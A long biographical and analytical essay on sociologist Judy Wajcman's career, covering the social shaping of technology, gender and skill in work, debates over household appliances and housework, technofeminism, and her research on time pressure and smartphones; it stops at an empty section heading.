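# The career of Judy Wajcman, sociologist of technology, gender and work

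## Cambridge, Edinburgh and the social shaping of technology, to 1985

Judy Wajcman, born in Australia in 1950, is a sociologist of technology, gender and work. She helped to establish science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make science and technology and how these affect society, and she brought feminist analysis into the field. She held the Anthony Giddens Chair in Sociology at the London School of Economics (LSE) until 2022 and is now emeritus professor there. From 2019 to 2025, according to LSE's profile *Judy Wajcman*, she led a project on women in data science and AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Her career matters to debates about AI because she has argued since the 1980s that technology does not develop by itself, so people can influence what kind of technology they get. In an interview with Mangelsdorf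 (2021), *Open up the Culture of Masculinity in Computer Technology*, she applied this argument to biased algorithms. She said that many AI researchers expect to remove the bias by technical means, whereas STS scholars see a social problem that depends partly on who designs the algorithms.

### Education and first posts

Wajcman's first degree is uncertain. AcademicInfluence's page *Judy Wajcman* lists a bachelor's degree in sociology from the University of Melbourne, but the site draws on Wikipedia, and her university and professional society do not name a first degree in their biographies of her. Her doctorate from Cambridge is better documented. *Bernal Prize 2021* (2021), published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, the main international society for STS, records that it was on women, co-operatives and industrial democracy (the idea that workers should share in running the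 firms that employ them).

From 1978 to 1980 Wajcman held the Norman Laski Research Fellowship at St John's College, Cambridge. Some accounts call her the first woman to hold that award, and others the first woman fellow of the college. She cannot have been the first woman fellow, because the college's chronology, *Women at St John's*, lists Kathleen Wheeler as the first. The college appointed Wheeler in October 1981, a year after the fellows voted to change the statutes and admit women. It had already given awards to women without making them members, including a studentship that Eileen Rubery won in 1971. The Laski award seems to have been similar, since the University of Cambridge (2001) advertised it two decades later as a one-year "senior studentship" for research related to business or management. The college's records are therefore compatible with Wajcman being the first woman to hold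 the award, although the chronology does not mention her.

### *Women in Control*

*Women in control: Dilemmas of a workers' co-operative* (Wajcman, 1983) is on the same subject as her doctorate. The co-operative was almost certainly Fakenham Enterprises, which a group of women ran in a small Norfolk town from 1972 to 1977.

Tribune's *The Fakenham Work-In at 50* (2022) recounts the events there, which make an unusually good test of industrial democracy. In 1972 the shoe manufacturer Sexton, Son & Everard decided to close its Fakenham factory, where 45 women worked. Their union, which was negotiating to save another factory in Norwich, accepted the closure without consulting them. On 17 March twenty of the women barricaded themselves inside. They stayed for eighteen weeks and kept the machines running. They had mostly sewn leather shoe uppers before, but now they taught each other more skills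 and made skirts, waistcoats and bags, each woman working at her own pace and making a garment from start to finish. In July Scott Bader, a commonly owned chemical company, gave them £2,500 to set up a permanent co-operative.

This gave the women a good deal of control over the work itself. The feminist historian Sheila Rowbotham reported in 1973 that divisions between skilled and unskilled women, and between young and old, had begun to disappear, and that some husbands had taken on housework, though others complained. The women had less control over the market. They worked without pay for some time, and the business folded after five years. The more heroic versions of the story also call for some caution. When the political historian Jonathan Moss interviewed participants decades later, many did not regard the occupation as a turning point in their politics. One of them had told a local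 paper that they were "just trying to save our jobs".

Collom observes in *The Bases of Women's Support* that writers on workplace democracy largely neglected women and had in mind white men in traditional factory jobs. The Fakenham women had to settle among themselves who counted as skilled, a question that also led towards the study of technology. Wajcman told Mangelsdorf that the British feminists who studied work in the 1980s, including herself and Cynthia Cockburn, found a close connection between what people called technical skill and what they thought of as masculine. Cockburn studied the printing trade, where the idea of skill rested on craft tradition, physical strength and union organisation.

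### Edinburgh and the beginnings of STS

Wajcman's first post was at the University of Edinburgh, where the sociologist Donald MacKenzie also worked. MacKenzie had trained in applied mathematics and then taken a doctorate in the university's Science Studies Unit, a small group that was developing what its members called the Strong Programme. Its central rule came from the philosopher and sociologist David Bloor, who wanted scholars to look for the same kinds of material, psychological and social causes whether a belief was true or false. Scholars had tended to look for social causes only of false beliefs, and to treat reason and evidence as enough to explain true ones. In his doctoral work, MacKenzie studied Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher, leading British statisticians of three successive generations who had all been eugenicists, and asked how that commitment had affected the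 mathematics they developed.

In Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, MacKenzie distinguishes two meanings of STS. "Science, technology and society" concerned public policy and the responsibilities of scientists, and had roots in the 1960s or before. "Science and technology studies", the academic field, hardly existed until the 1980s, when sociologists who had studied science turned to technology and met historians who were already studying it. MacKenzie counts the arrival of gender studies among the field's important moments, and in that connection mentions *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), the reader he edited with Wajcman. By the time it appeared, Wajcman had moved to the University of New South Wales in Sydney.

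### The case against technological determinism

According to Pittinsky (2019), the two editors coined the phrase "social shaping of technology" in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*. The phrase names the view that social interests, money and institutions influence which technologies people build and in what form. The editors complained that social scientists had concentrated on the effects of technology and had neglected the prior question of what had shaped that technology.

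MacKenzie and Wajcman argued against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and is the main cause of social change. They made the case in an introductory essay, which they updated in 1999, as Hsu and Everuss note in *Donald MacKenzie & Judy Wajcman's Social Shaping of Technology*. In the later version, they separate determinism as a theory of technology from determinism as a theory of society, and are much less critical of the theory of society.

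*Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) illustrates that theory with the stirrup. The historian Lynn White had argued that stirrups let a rider fight at full charge without falling off, that this way of fighting was effective but very expensive, and that feudal society grew up to support the warriors who practised it. But the Anglo-Saxons had no feudalism of this kind before the Norman Conquest, whether or not they had the stirrup. Feudalism also required other conditions, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. Technology is therefore one cause among several, but MacKenzie and Wajcman do not conclude that its effects are negligible. They opened both editions with an article by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that a design can close off some social options and open others.

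MacKenzie and Wajcman object mainly to the theory of technology that assumes technical change comes to society from outside. They think this mistake has political consequences, because people who believe that technology just changes will ask how to adapt to it and leave the question of how to shape it out of public debate.

Technology has not developed simply through engineers applying what scientists discover. The watermill, the plough, the spinning jenny and even the steam engine owed little to existing science. The connection has been much closer since the late nineteenth century, but engineers still take from science what helps them with problems they already have, which somebody has to set.

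MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that most invention is the gradual modification of what exists, but they deny that this fixes the direction of technical change. Their best example comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the German chemical firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors. The firm learned to combine substances with hydrogen at high pressure, first to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, and finally petrol from coal. The American company Du Pont adopted the processes for ammonia and wood alcohol but did not go on to petrol, although that seemed the obvious next step. The German state wanted fuel that did not depend on imports in wartime, and Du Pont was under no such pressure. The comparison is stronger evidence than a single history would be, because the two firms had much the same chemistry available and stopped at different points.

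Cost is another possible influence on technology. The editors' example, again from Hughes, is Edison's light bulb. Edison had to compete with gas on price, and the copper in the supply wires was a crucial expense. A lamp with resistance R that carries a current I uses power equal to I²R, so to halve the current and keep the power the same, Edison needed a filament with four times the resistance. The power lost in the wires is also proportional to the square of the current, so at half the current, a wire with a quarter of the copper wastes no more power than before. Edison therefore looked for a high-resistance filament. He used Ohm's and Joule's laws to relate current, resistance and power, but the prices of copper and gaslight determined his target.

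MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that prices are themselves social, which answers a possible determinist objection that explaining technology by prices only replaces one impersonal force with another. Employers typically pay women less than men, partly because of the unequal division of housework and childcare. A machine that replaces women's labour must therefore be cheaper to be worth buying than one that replaces men's, which can affect which machines get built. The editors present this as a mechanism that deserves systematic study, not as an established result. States also intervene. The American military supported semiconductor electronics early on, when the new devices were worse by most commercial standards than the valves they later replaced.

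### How the refrigerator got its hum

The 1985 edition took its subtitle from a chapter by Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, on why kitchens have electric refrigerators when gas ones also worked.

Electric and gas refrigerators both cool by letting a liquid evaporate, which draws heat from the food compartment, but they recover the liquid differently. In the electric machine, a humming motor drives a compressor, which squeezes the vapour until it gives up its heat and condenses. In the gas machine, known as an absorption refrigerator, a small flame drives ammonia out of a solution in water. The ammonia condenses, evaporates to produce the cooling, and dissolves in the water again. This cycle needs no motor, so the machine is silent and has few parts that can wear out. It may also have been safer. The Wilson Quarterly's *Dynamic Duo Confronts Refrigerator Menace* explains that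 early refrigerants were poisonous and that systems with moving parts were bound to leak; Albert Einstein took up refrigerator design in the 1920s after reading of a family killed by leaking gases.

The two designs had very unequal backing. General Electric, General Motors and Westinghouse all made electric refrigerators and could spend heavily on research and advertising. General Electric had another reason to spend, because it also sold equipment to electricity companies, and an appliance that ran day and night would increase demand for electricity. The only substantial American manufacturer of gas refrigerators was Servel, which used a Swedish design that Electrolux sold in Europe. Cowan attributes the outcome to the electric machine's richer and more aggressive sponsors. The gas refrigerator belongs with what she calls "failed machines". The journalist Maggie Koerth-Baker defines these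 as "technologies that worked just fine, but that we don't use today", in a passage reprinted in Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all 'failed' technology as failure* (2012).

The case shows that a workable alternative existed, so the success of the electric refrigerator does not prove it was the only practical design. It does not show that gas would have won, or served households better, with equal investment, because gas never received equal investment. Some early gas machines were faulty because their makers sold them before perfecting the automatic controls for fuel and cooling water. Servel's continuous flame avoided this problem, but buyers may have remembered it. The large companies may also have chosen electricity partly because their engineers thought it had better prospects, in which case technical merit partly explains the investment.

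### Do physical and economic limits decide in the end?

A determinist can generalize this last doubt by arguing that social circumstances may explain temporary departures from the best design, but that the constraints of materials and cost will lead to its adoption in the long run.

MacKenzie and Wajcman largely agree that materials limit how technology can be shaped. They chose the word "shaping" over the more fashionable "construction" in part because "construction" might suggest that there was nothing solid about the result. One of their examples is James Finley, who patented a suspension bridge in the early nineteenth-century United States. Finley set the sag of the cables at between a sixth and a seventh of the span to make the arithmetic easy for the local craftsmen who would pay to use the patent. He made this choice for commercial reasons but within physical limits, and some of the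 bridges still collapsed.

They dispute what counts as "best". A machine that is best for an employer may not be best for the workers, and what men judge best may not suit women. The refrigerator is a small example, since absorption models still make sense in caravans and other places without reliable electricity.

They argue, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, that early luck can have lasting effects even when everyone agrees on the standard, a process Arthur calls path dependence. As people use a technology, engineers find and fix its weak points, so adoption improves performance. A design that gets ahead by accident attracts more of this effort, while its rival does not improve. Later observers find the winner better and mistake this result of its success for the cause.

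The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have attacked the idea, with some success. If a clearly superior rival exists, they argue, somebody has an incentive to rescue it, for example by selling it below cost until it finds a market. They also showed that the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, is weak, because the evidence that other layouts are faster is ambiguous at best. MacKenzie and Wajcman concede both points and fall back on a more modest claim, that where the merits of the alternatives are uncertain or disputed, the low-risk course is to improve the existing technology. This claim covers many real decisions, probably including the choice of refrigerator in the 1920s, when neither machine was yet very good, but it falls well short of refuting determinism.

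The editors also criticised their own first edition, writing that in 1985 they had thought mainly about how social relations influence machines and had neglected how machines influence social relations. Cockburn had already asked in 1983 whether gender shapes technology and whether technology shapes gender, and Wajcman pursued both questions in *Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991).

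## Gender, technology and management, 1985 to 2008

Wajcman moved from Sydney to the University of Warwick in England and then to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Her CV on the website of the European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference organiser, lists her as professor of sociology at the ANU from 1995 to 2008 but omits Sydney and Warwick. During her ANU professorship she also worked in Britain as a fellow at the University of Manchester (1999–2000), visiting Centennial Professor at the LSE (2000–2004), and senior research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute (2007–2008).

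In this period Wajcman mainly studied two questions that Cockburn had raised about gender and technology. In 1991 she stressed how men had shaped technology to women's disadvantage. By 2004 she thought this account had given too little weight to what women do with technology and to their chances of changing it.

### Skill and masculinity

*Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991) covered technologies including refrigerators, contraceptives, houses, cars, word processors and weapons. Wajcman (2004) explains in *TechnoFeminism* that in each chapter of the earlier book she first asked how a technology had affected women and men differently, and then how relations between the sexes had affected the technology.

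Wajcman came to the subject through Marxist debates of the 1970s about the labour process, the way employers organise and control work. Followers of Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* argued that employers use new machines to break skilled jobs into simple ones, which are cheaper to fill and easier to supervise. The historian David Noble found an example in American factories after the Second World War. Engineers could automate a machine tool by "record playback", in which the machine copied a skilled machinist's movements, or by "numerical control", in which it followed a mathematical program written by a technician. Aerospace companies and their suppliers suppressed record playback because they wanted to depend less on unionised machinists, but then found that they still needed skilled machinists to run the new machines.

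Wajcman and other socialist feminists objected that this theory ignored the sex of the workers. Male workers, as well as employers, had an interest in who used the machines. During the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen had kept women out of skilled technical jobs to protect their own conditions, and Cockburn's history of British typesetting showed that their successors did the same. Newspaper and printing employers wanted to replace hot-metal typesetting with computerised photocomposition. They chose the typewriter's QWERTY keyboard over the traditional one. This devalued the male compositors' skill and let employers hire women at lower wages. The compositors accepted the new equipment but fought for the sole right to operate it, and they kept unskilled women out. Cockburn found that they had experienced the change as an affront to their manhood as well as a threat to their wages.

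The history of the typewriter helps to explain why. The American company Remington built the first commercial models in the 1870s in its sewing-machine workshops. Like sewing machines, they stood on cast-iron tables, and the typist used a pedal to return the carriage. Writers compared typing to playing the piano, a common pastime of educated middle-class girls, and declared typing suitable for women. Male stenographers took up typing in the 1880s but gradually disappeared from the work, and men sitting at keyboards did not seem natural again until the personal computer arrived almost a century later. The compositors were therefore moving to a keyboard that offices had long treated as a woman's tool.

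These cases show that a task can pass from one sex to the other while the hand movements stay much the same, so the nature of the task does not explain who does it. They are less informative about pay, because compositors knew a good deal besides how to press keys and case histories do not measure skill independently. They therefore cannot show how much of the wage gap comes from labelling men's work as skilled and how much comes from differences in training.

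The term "useful arts", which is older than "technology", covered needlework and spinning as well as metalwork and mining. In the late nineteenth century engineers organised themselves as a profession of white middle-class men, and by the 1930s "technology" had come to mean applied science. Wajcman concludes that the association of technology with men is fairly recent and rests partly on a definition that leaves out much of what women made and knew.

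In her conversation with Mangelsdorf, Wajcman traced the same process in computing. Women were heavily involved in early coding. As computer science became a high-status profession with its own courses of study, their numbers stopped rising and in the 1980s began to fall. The number of American women taking a first degree in the subject nearly halved between 1984 and 1999. That could reflect a fall in students of either sex, but women's share of American jobs in information technology, electronics and communications also fell, from 37 per cent in 1993 to 28 per cent by about 2000.

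In the same period, women entered law, medicine and business schools in unprecedented numbers. Those professions also require long training and long hours, so these demands cannot fully explain why women stayed out of computing. Wajcman argues that computing inherited the link between technical mastery and manliness from the older trades, and that the hacker who enjoys a sixteen-hour day replaced the craftsman. Her explanation fits the pattern but does not rule out other causes, such as what girls study at school.

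### *Managing Like a Man*

From the 1970s, many campaigns tried to bring girls into science through encouragement and better schooling. Wajcman thinks they had limited success because they required women to adapt to existing careers but required nothing comparable of men. A scientific career, for example, requires long unbroken periods of study and research, which are hard to combine with looking after children.

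She applied this argument to companies in *Managing Like a Man* (1998), a study of senior managers in multinational corporations. She found that men were the standard for managers in the dominant culture of these organisations, so women who reached senior posts still seemed out of place. If the definition of a good manager is itself male, women who want promotion will have to manage as men do, and a supposed talent for empathy will not help them much. That would undermine a popular forecast of the time, that women would have an advantage because modern companies would need a softer, more co-operative style of management.

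Research on senior managers covers only people who stayed and won promotion. It can describe the culture they work in, but it cannot by itself establish how many women left because of that culture or how many would have done well under a different one. Wajcman later suggested, more speculatively, that some women take the contraceptive pill and then hormone replacement therapy partly to fit the male pattern of an uninterrupted career, but she gave no figures for how common this is. She and Paul Edwards wrote about the workplace more generally in *The Politics of Working Life* (2005).

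### Do household appliances save women time?

Marxist feminists, including Wajcman, had argued that nobody could understand paid work without studying women's unpaid work at home. One puzzle was why machines had not reduced that unpaid work more. In 1974 Joann Vanek compared time diaries from different decades and argued that the time American women spent on housework had barely changed since the 1920s, although almost every known appliance had spread in the meantime. The sociologist Allison Daminger explains in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that Vanek's finding concerned women without paid jobs; employed women did less housework than their predecessors. Jonathan Gershuny and John Robinson replied to Vanek that domestic technology had significantly reduced women's routine housework between 1965 and 1985.

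In *Appliances and their impact* (2004), Bittman, Rice and Wajcman pointed out that neither side in the debate over appliances and housework knew which households owned which appliances. Both sides had used the passage of time as a proxy for ownership, because more households owned appliances in later decades. The researchers used the 1997 Australian Time Use Survey, in which the national statistics office recorded in detail how people spent their time and which appliances they had at home. This let them compare the housework of women with and without a given appliance. They found that appliances were rarely associated with less unpaid work for women, and that some were associated with more.

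They also concluded that technology had done little to change the division of housework between women and men. Other figures from the same survey, in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, 1999*, show that the division was unequal among couples in which both partners did similar hours of paid work, so men's longer hours in paid jobs cannot explain the gap.

| Age of male partner | Women's housework per day | Men's housework per day |
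|---|---|---|
| 15–29 | 1 h 56 min | 48 min |
| 30–39 | 2 h 30 min | 58 min |
| 40–49 | 2 h 27 min | 42 min |
| 50–59 | 3 h 2 min | 49 min |
| 60 and over | 3 h 29 min | 58 min |

Housework here means cooking, cleaning and laundry. Men did more of the gardening and repairs, but women's total remained higher at every age.

The finding that some appliances increase housework is much less secure. Gershuny objected in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that a difference between households at one moment does not show a change in any household over time. If a dishwasher cuts the time needed to clean up after a meal from thirty minutes to twenty, a family that eats three meals a day at home will spend an hour a day cleaning up instead of an hour and a half. A couple who eat one meal a day at home and have no dishwasher will spend half an hour. A survey of the two homes would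 find that the family with the dishwasher spends twice as long cleaning up, although the machine saves them thirty minutes a day.

How much people like to cook and how clean they want the floor to be may affect both how much housework they do and whether they buy a machine. Researchers cannot adjust for these preferences as they can for differences that a survey measures, such as the number of children, a problem statisticians call unmeasured heterogeneity. Gershuny argued that Bittman and colleagues acknowledged this problem but did not avoid it. He also denied that the Australian data offered a "unique opportunity", since many diary studies after 1980 had recorded household equipment. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2003) had called the survey "unique among official surveys" in the summary of their working paper, but the summary of the published article already called it "rare".

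Gershuny is right about cause, because researchers could show that an appliance adds to housework only by following the same households before and after they bought it, or by finding a reason for buying it that was unrelated to how much housework they did. But comparisons between decades also have a weakness, because much else changed while appliances spread, including women's employment and the supply of ready-made meals. The Australian study does show that women in well-equipped homes did not usually do noticeably less housework than women in other homes.

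The answer also depends on what counts as housework. Daminger reports that the time women spent on cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly fell over the twentieth century. The economist Valerie Ramey used a broader definition that includes shopping and childcare, and found that household work per person rose slightly, with women doing less and men more. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, March 2009* shows that women's household work in the broad sense hardly changed between 1992 and 2006, from 33 hours 22 minutes a week to 33 hours 43 minutes. Within that total, childcare rose by an hour and ten minutes and everything else fell by about fifty minutes.

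A machine that speeds up a task might not free much time, for several plausible reasons. Standards of cleanliness rose as appliances spread, although Daminger knows of no proof that the appliances caused this. Families also stopped sending out the laundry or employing servants, so one woman with machines did what several people had done before. Wajcman adds that designers have paid little attention to housework. Prototypes of the "smart house" controlled heating, lighting, security and entertainment, which suited a buyer much like the designer. Meanwhile, employed women saved time more effectively by buying restaurant meals, takeaways and almost-ready food.

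### Between pessimism and cyberfeminism

Wajcman wrote *TechnoFeminism* partly to correct her earlier work. Looking back, she found the tone of *Feminism Confronts Technology* "rather negative" about the chances of redesigning technology for equality. That book had presented technology as something that men shaped and women had to live with.

Radical feminists of the 1980s had gone much further. The network FINRRAGE, which opposed genetic and reproductive engineering, saw in vitro fertilisation as an attempt by men to take over women's power to bear children. Maria Mies, who shared this view, held that it made no difference whether women or men controlled such technology, because domination was part of its method. Wajcman credits these writers with asking about the design of technology as well as its misuse. She objects that they treated all women as alike and naturally nurturing, and underestimated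 how far women's own demand for fertility treatment would drive its development.

Radical feminists had been gloomy about technology, but the cyberfeminists of the 1990s were hopeful. Their leading British writer, Sadie Plant, accepted that industrial technology had been patriarchal but thought digital networks were different because they had no centre, developed unpredictably and escaped men's control. She thought these networks suited women, whom she considered better at doing several things at once, and she traced programming back to weaving. Other writers hoped that people would leave their sex behind online, where nobody could see their bodies.

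Wajcman mainly objects that Plant's argument is an optimistic form of technological determinism. It also depends on a fixed idea of what women are like, which feminists had disputed for decades. And if digital technology is feminine by nature, regardless of who owns or uses it, women have no need to organise politically. The telephone exchange and the typing pool, which Plant celebrated as part of women's history with technology, do not help her case because women did subordinate work in both.

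Wajcman discusses the hope of escaping gender online through a well-known story about a male psychiatrist who joined an internet chat service as "Julie", a severely disabled woman. Many women confided in Julie and felt betrayed when they learned the truth. Cyberfeminists took the story as proof that people could choose a new identity. Wajcman points out that the women had confided in Julie because they believed she was a woman, and that disabled women were the first to suspect her. Wajcman also says the story mixes fact with fiction, so it is weak evidence for either side.

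Wajcman was more sympathetic to Donna Haraway, the American theorist who used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to question the boundary between nature and technology. Haraway combined hope with criticism of the companies and armed forces that pay for much research. But Wajcman thought Haraway gave more weight to images and language than to the material conditions of people's lives.

Wajcman's own position, technofeminism, is that technology is both a source and a consequence of gender relations. Her best illustration is Cockburn and Susan Ormrod's study of the microwave oven. Manufacturers first expected single men to use it for reheating food, and shops sold it beside televisions and hi-fi equipment. Few people bought it when it was sold this way. Women started using it for ordinary cooking, and manufacturers and shops turned it into a kitchen appliance, sold beside washing machines.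 Users had changed what the machine was for, and its new place in the shop reinforced the idea that cooking was women's work.

The same object can also mean different things to women in different places. A mobile phone may give a young woman in a rich country more freedom, but its manufacture depends on factory labour and on coltan, a scarce mineral. Wajcman describes how rising coltan prices intensified fighting between militias in Central Africa, where women were raped and forced to depend on prostitution.

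Wajcman draws the political conclusion that women need to take part in designing technology, because those who design it influence how everyone lives. The microwave study suggests that their presence may not be enough. The development teams included women home economists, who tested the ovens by cooking in them. The engineers did not regard the women's knowledge of cooking as technical, and the women had little influence, as the neglect of browning shows. Wajcman acknowledges the problem, saying that women's entry into technical work would both require a challenge to its male culture and be one, but this leaves open how many women would be needed, and in what positions. The argument became the basis of her later research on women in AI jobs.

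### The dispute with Grint and Woolgar

Wajcman's middle position also faces an objection from the sociologists Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar (1995), who thought that feminists had not gone far enough in rejecting determinism. They argued that feminist and constructivist critics of determinism remained committed to a form of essentialism, the belief that a thing has a fixed nature whatever people make of it. In their view, a critic who claims that men build their interests into a machine, which then harms women, has only replaced a fixed technical nature with a fixed political one.

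Grint and Woolgar used the example of reproductive technologies, on which feminists had reached opposite verdicts. In 1970 Shulamith Firestone welcomed the artificial womb as a way to free women from childbearing, whereas FINRRAGE saw the new techniques as an attack on women. Grint and Woolgar wanted a "post-essentialist" approach, in which the effects of a technology would always depend on how people interpret it. They believed that their colleagues held back from this approach because of an unfounded fear of relativism.

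The fear was partly political, because campaigners who say that a drug or a machine harms women need the harm to be more than one interpretation among others. In *Reflections on gender and technology studies* (2000), Wajcman resisted the general move towards interpretation. She found the new research on technology as culture, which concentrated on images and consumers, exciting and productive, but thought it had contributed to a neglect of design. Without studies of design, she thought, nobody could fully explain how gender enters into the making of technology.

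In *TechnoFeminism* she conceded part of the objection, agreeing that earlier feminists, herself included, had often treated men's interests as fixed in advance and then looked for them in technology. She now argued that interests and technologies take shape together, and that users can change what a technology is for, as women did when they used the telephone, which was meant for business, to talk with family and friends. In *From Women and Technology to Gendered Technoscience* (2007), she again rejected both the early pessimism and what she called the "unwarranted optimism" of the 1990s.

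Wajcman thought there was more to a technology than how people interpret it. Its materials limit what people can make of it, and some people never get the chance to interpret it because they have no part in its development. For this reason, she criticised actor-network theory, which explains technologies through the alliances of people and things that support them. Its best-known advocate, Bruno Latour, told the story of Aramis, a failed Parisian transport system of small separate cabins, through the engineers, officials and politicians involved. Wajcman suggested that women might have had good reason to avoid a small cabin shared with strangers. She had no evidence from passengers, but her point was that a researcher who follows only the active participants will not notice who is missing.

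The contraceptive pill is a harder case for Grint and Woolgar. Wajcman takes the example from the historian Nelly Oudshoorn. Gregory Pincus, who led the research, could have chosen a cycle of any length. He decided on twenty days of pills a month to imitate what he regarded as the normal menstrual cycle, so women on the pill had a regular four-week cycle. Grint and Woolgar could reply that "normal" was itself an interpretation, and Wajcman would agree, since this is how Pincus's ideas entered the design. But the pill's effect on women's bodies did not depend on whether they considered it a liberation or an imposition.

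## The LSE, time pressure and the automation debate, 2009 to 2019

Wajcman joined the LSE in 2009 as Anthony Giddens Professor of Sociology and also headed the sociology department. At about the same time she became president of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), after co-editing *The Handbook of Science and Technology Studies* in 2008. The society dates her presidency to 2009–2011. The CV published by European Forum Alpbach gives 2010–2013, but the society is the better authority on its own officers.

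In 2013 the American Sociological Association gave Wajcman its William F. Ogburn Career Achievement Award, which recognises research on communication and information technology. The University of Geneva awarded her an honorary doctorate in 2015, and in 2016 the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected her a fellow.

### Why people feel rushed

Wajcman's main subject in these years was time. In her appliance study, she had asked whether machines reduce housework. In *Pressed for Time* (2015), she asked more broadly why people who own so many time-saving devices feel short of time.

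The American researcher John Robinson had been asking adults since 1965 whether they always felt rushed. The proportion who said yes rose from 25 to 35 per cent over forty years. Wajcman found little evidence for the explanation popularised by the economist Juliet Schor, that people were working longer. Average working hours had hardly changed in the United States, Australia, Finland and Sweden, and they had fallen in France and Germany, where governments had reduced them. Time-use surveys showed that Americans had more free time in 2010 than in 1965, and surveys across nineteen countries produced similar results.

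Wajcman's explanation begins with the household, because average hours per worker can fall while a couple's combined hours rise. Suppose a man works 45 hours a week and his wife has no paid job. If he cuts his hours to 40 and she takes a job of 30 hours, average hours per worker fall from 45 to 35. But together they now work 70 hours instead of 45, and nobody is at home during the day. When Wajcman wrote, both parents had jobs in about 60 per cent of American two-parent households with children under eighteen.

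Averages also hide a growing gap between people who work very long hours and people who work few or none. Weeks of more than fifty hours are most common among managers and professionals, who often marry each other and have the most influence on public discussion of the subject.

The division of care adds to the pressure on women. Mothers who take paid jobs cut their housework, but by less than an hour for each hour of paid work. Counting paid and unpaid work together, they typically work five hours a week more than fathers and nineteen more than mothers without jobs. Parents of both sexes spend more time with their children than earlier generations did, but they also expect more of themselves. Wajcman reports that 47 per cent of employed mothers felt they spent too little time with their children, compared with 18 per cent of mothers without jobs. Fathers had increased their time with children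 three times as much at weekends as on workdays, leaving most of the weekday routine to mothers.

Scheduling makes matters worse. *Speed Kills*, a review of the book in The Nation, recounts Wajcman's view that the decline of the nine-to-five job has made it harder for families and friends to find time together. The mother usually has to negotiate who will collect the children and when everyone can eat. She may do this in her head at the office, so a diary will record the time as paid work.

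Other research supports the emphasis on gender. *Under Pressure*, which compared the diaries of 708 Americans in 1975 with those of 964 in 1998, found that time pressure had increased significantly for women but not for men. In 1998 men with more free time felt less rushed, but women with more free time did not. *Feeling Rushed* (Craig and Brown, 2017), a study of 756 Australian couples with children, offers a possible reason. The mothers had less "pure" leisure than the fathers and more "contaminated" leisure, which overlaps with housework or childcare. Neither study shows how much of the rise from 25 to 35 per cent came from changes in households, and Wajcman does not estimate it.

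Gershuny, who had disputed her findings on appliances, thought that long hours had replaced leisure over the previous century as the way the rich displayed their status, which gave people a reason to describe themselves as busy. He found that paid work had declined overall and that people were not packing more activities into a day. Wajcman accepted this as part of the answer, but objected that managers do not freely choose long hours when their employers measure their performance and their jobs are insecure. Her research on managers had also shown that many senior men had a partner at home, whereas senior women generally had a partner with a career, which made a culture of long hours easier for men to join.

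### The difference with Hartmut Rosa

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa had already proposed a general theory of why time seems to speed up. Wajcman told Public Seminar in 2018 that theorists such as Rosa and Manuel Castells made sweeping claims about digital technology and acceleration without looking closely at how people live. She added that "these male theorists" never mentioned working mothers, housework or emotional labour.

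In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, Rosa defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. He distinguishes faster technology from faster social change, such as more frequent changes of job or partner, and from a faster pace of life, in which people do more things in a day. He points out that faster technology should by itself make life slower, because each task takes less time. A traveller who doubles their speed covers the same distance in half the time, but if the distance triples, the journey takes one and a half times as long as before. People run short of time when the amount they do grows faster than the speed at which they do it. Rosa therefore concludes that time has become scarce "even though" technology saves it, not because technology has become faster.

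Wajcman's charge of technological determinism does not fit this argument, and her complaint about housework is too broad. Rosa cites a 1975 American survey of 2,406 people, in which dishwasher owners spent one minute a day more at home than other people and laundry machine owners spent four minutes more. He takes this as evidence that households use the time they save to do more. Like the Australian appliance study, the survey compared different households at one point in time.

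The two sociologists still differ over what a theory of time should explain. Rosa wants to characterise modern society as a whole, so he compares average rates of growth and acceleration. Wajcman wants to know who is short of time and who bears the burden of other people's speed. For example, a customer saves time by ordering a meal through an app, while the courier spends much of the day waiting between jobs.

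Much of what they say is compatible, since a couple who take on a second job are doing more, as Rosa's theory requires. Rosa also believes that people compress their activities, for example by cooking and vacuuming at once, which would make life more hectic even if total working hours stayed the same. Gershuny's finding that days had not become more densely packed counts against this, but his measure did not cover simultaneous activities. Wajcman and Dodd still included a chapter by Rosa in their collection *The Sociology of Speed* (2016).

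### Smartphones and the pressure to reply

Wajcman accepts that phones and email can make people feel harried. In *Digital technology, work extension and acceleration society* (2018), she argues that employees answer messages quickly because colleagues have come to expect it, and that these expectations vary between workplaces. Volkswagen and Daimler in Germany, which have strong works councils to represent employees, restricted email at weekends and deleted messages that arrived during holidays. By contrast, two senior figures at Google wrote approvingly of mothers who went offline for a few hours in the evening and started sending work again at about nine.

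With Killian Mullan, Wajcman also compared British time diaries from before and after smartphones spread. They found only a small increase in work outside normal hours, mainly among managers and professionals. This is good evidence against the idea that smartphones transformed everyone's working day, although a diary may miss a quick look at a phone during dinner. The German policies are more ambiguous, because they show that an employer can stop smartphones from making people constantly available, but also that people may remain available unless somebody intervenes.

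Reviewers of *Pressed for Time* thought Wajcman was too relaxed about the companies behind the devices. The Nation's reviewer found her account of time pressure much stronger than her remedies and complained that she ignored how companies profit from their users' attention. Loeb, in *The Social Construction of Acceleration*, admired the book but raised a harder problem for her general theory. She had long argued that users can change what a technology is for, as women did with the microwave and the telephone. Loeb asked whether users can still do this with devices that report their actions to large corporations.

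Wajcman came to agree in part with these critics. In the Public Seminar interview, she said that the designers of social media use behavioural psychology to keep people online, because their companies' business depends on it. She welcomed the Center for Humane Technology, which promotes designs intended to improve users' wellbeing.

### Silicon Valley's calendars

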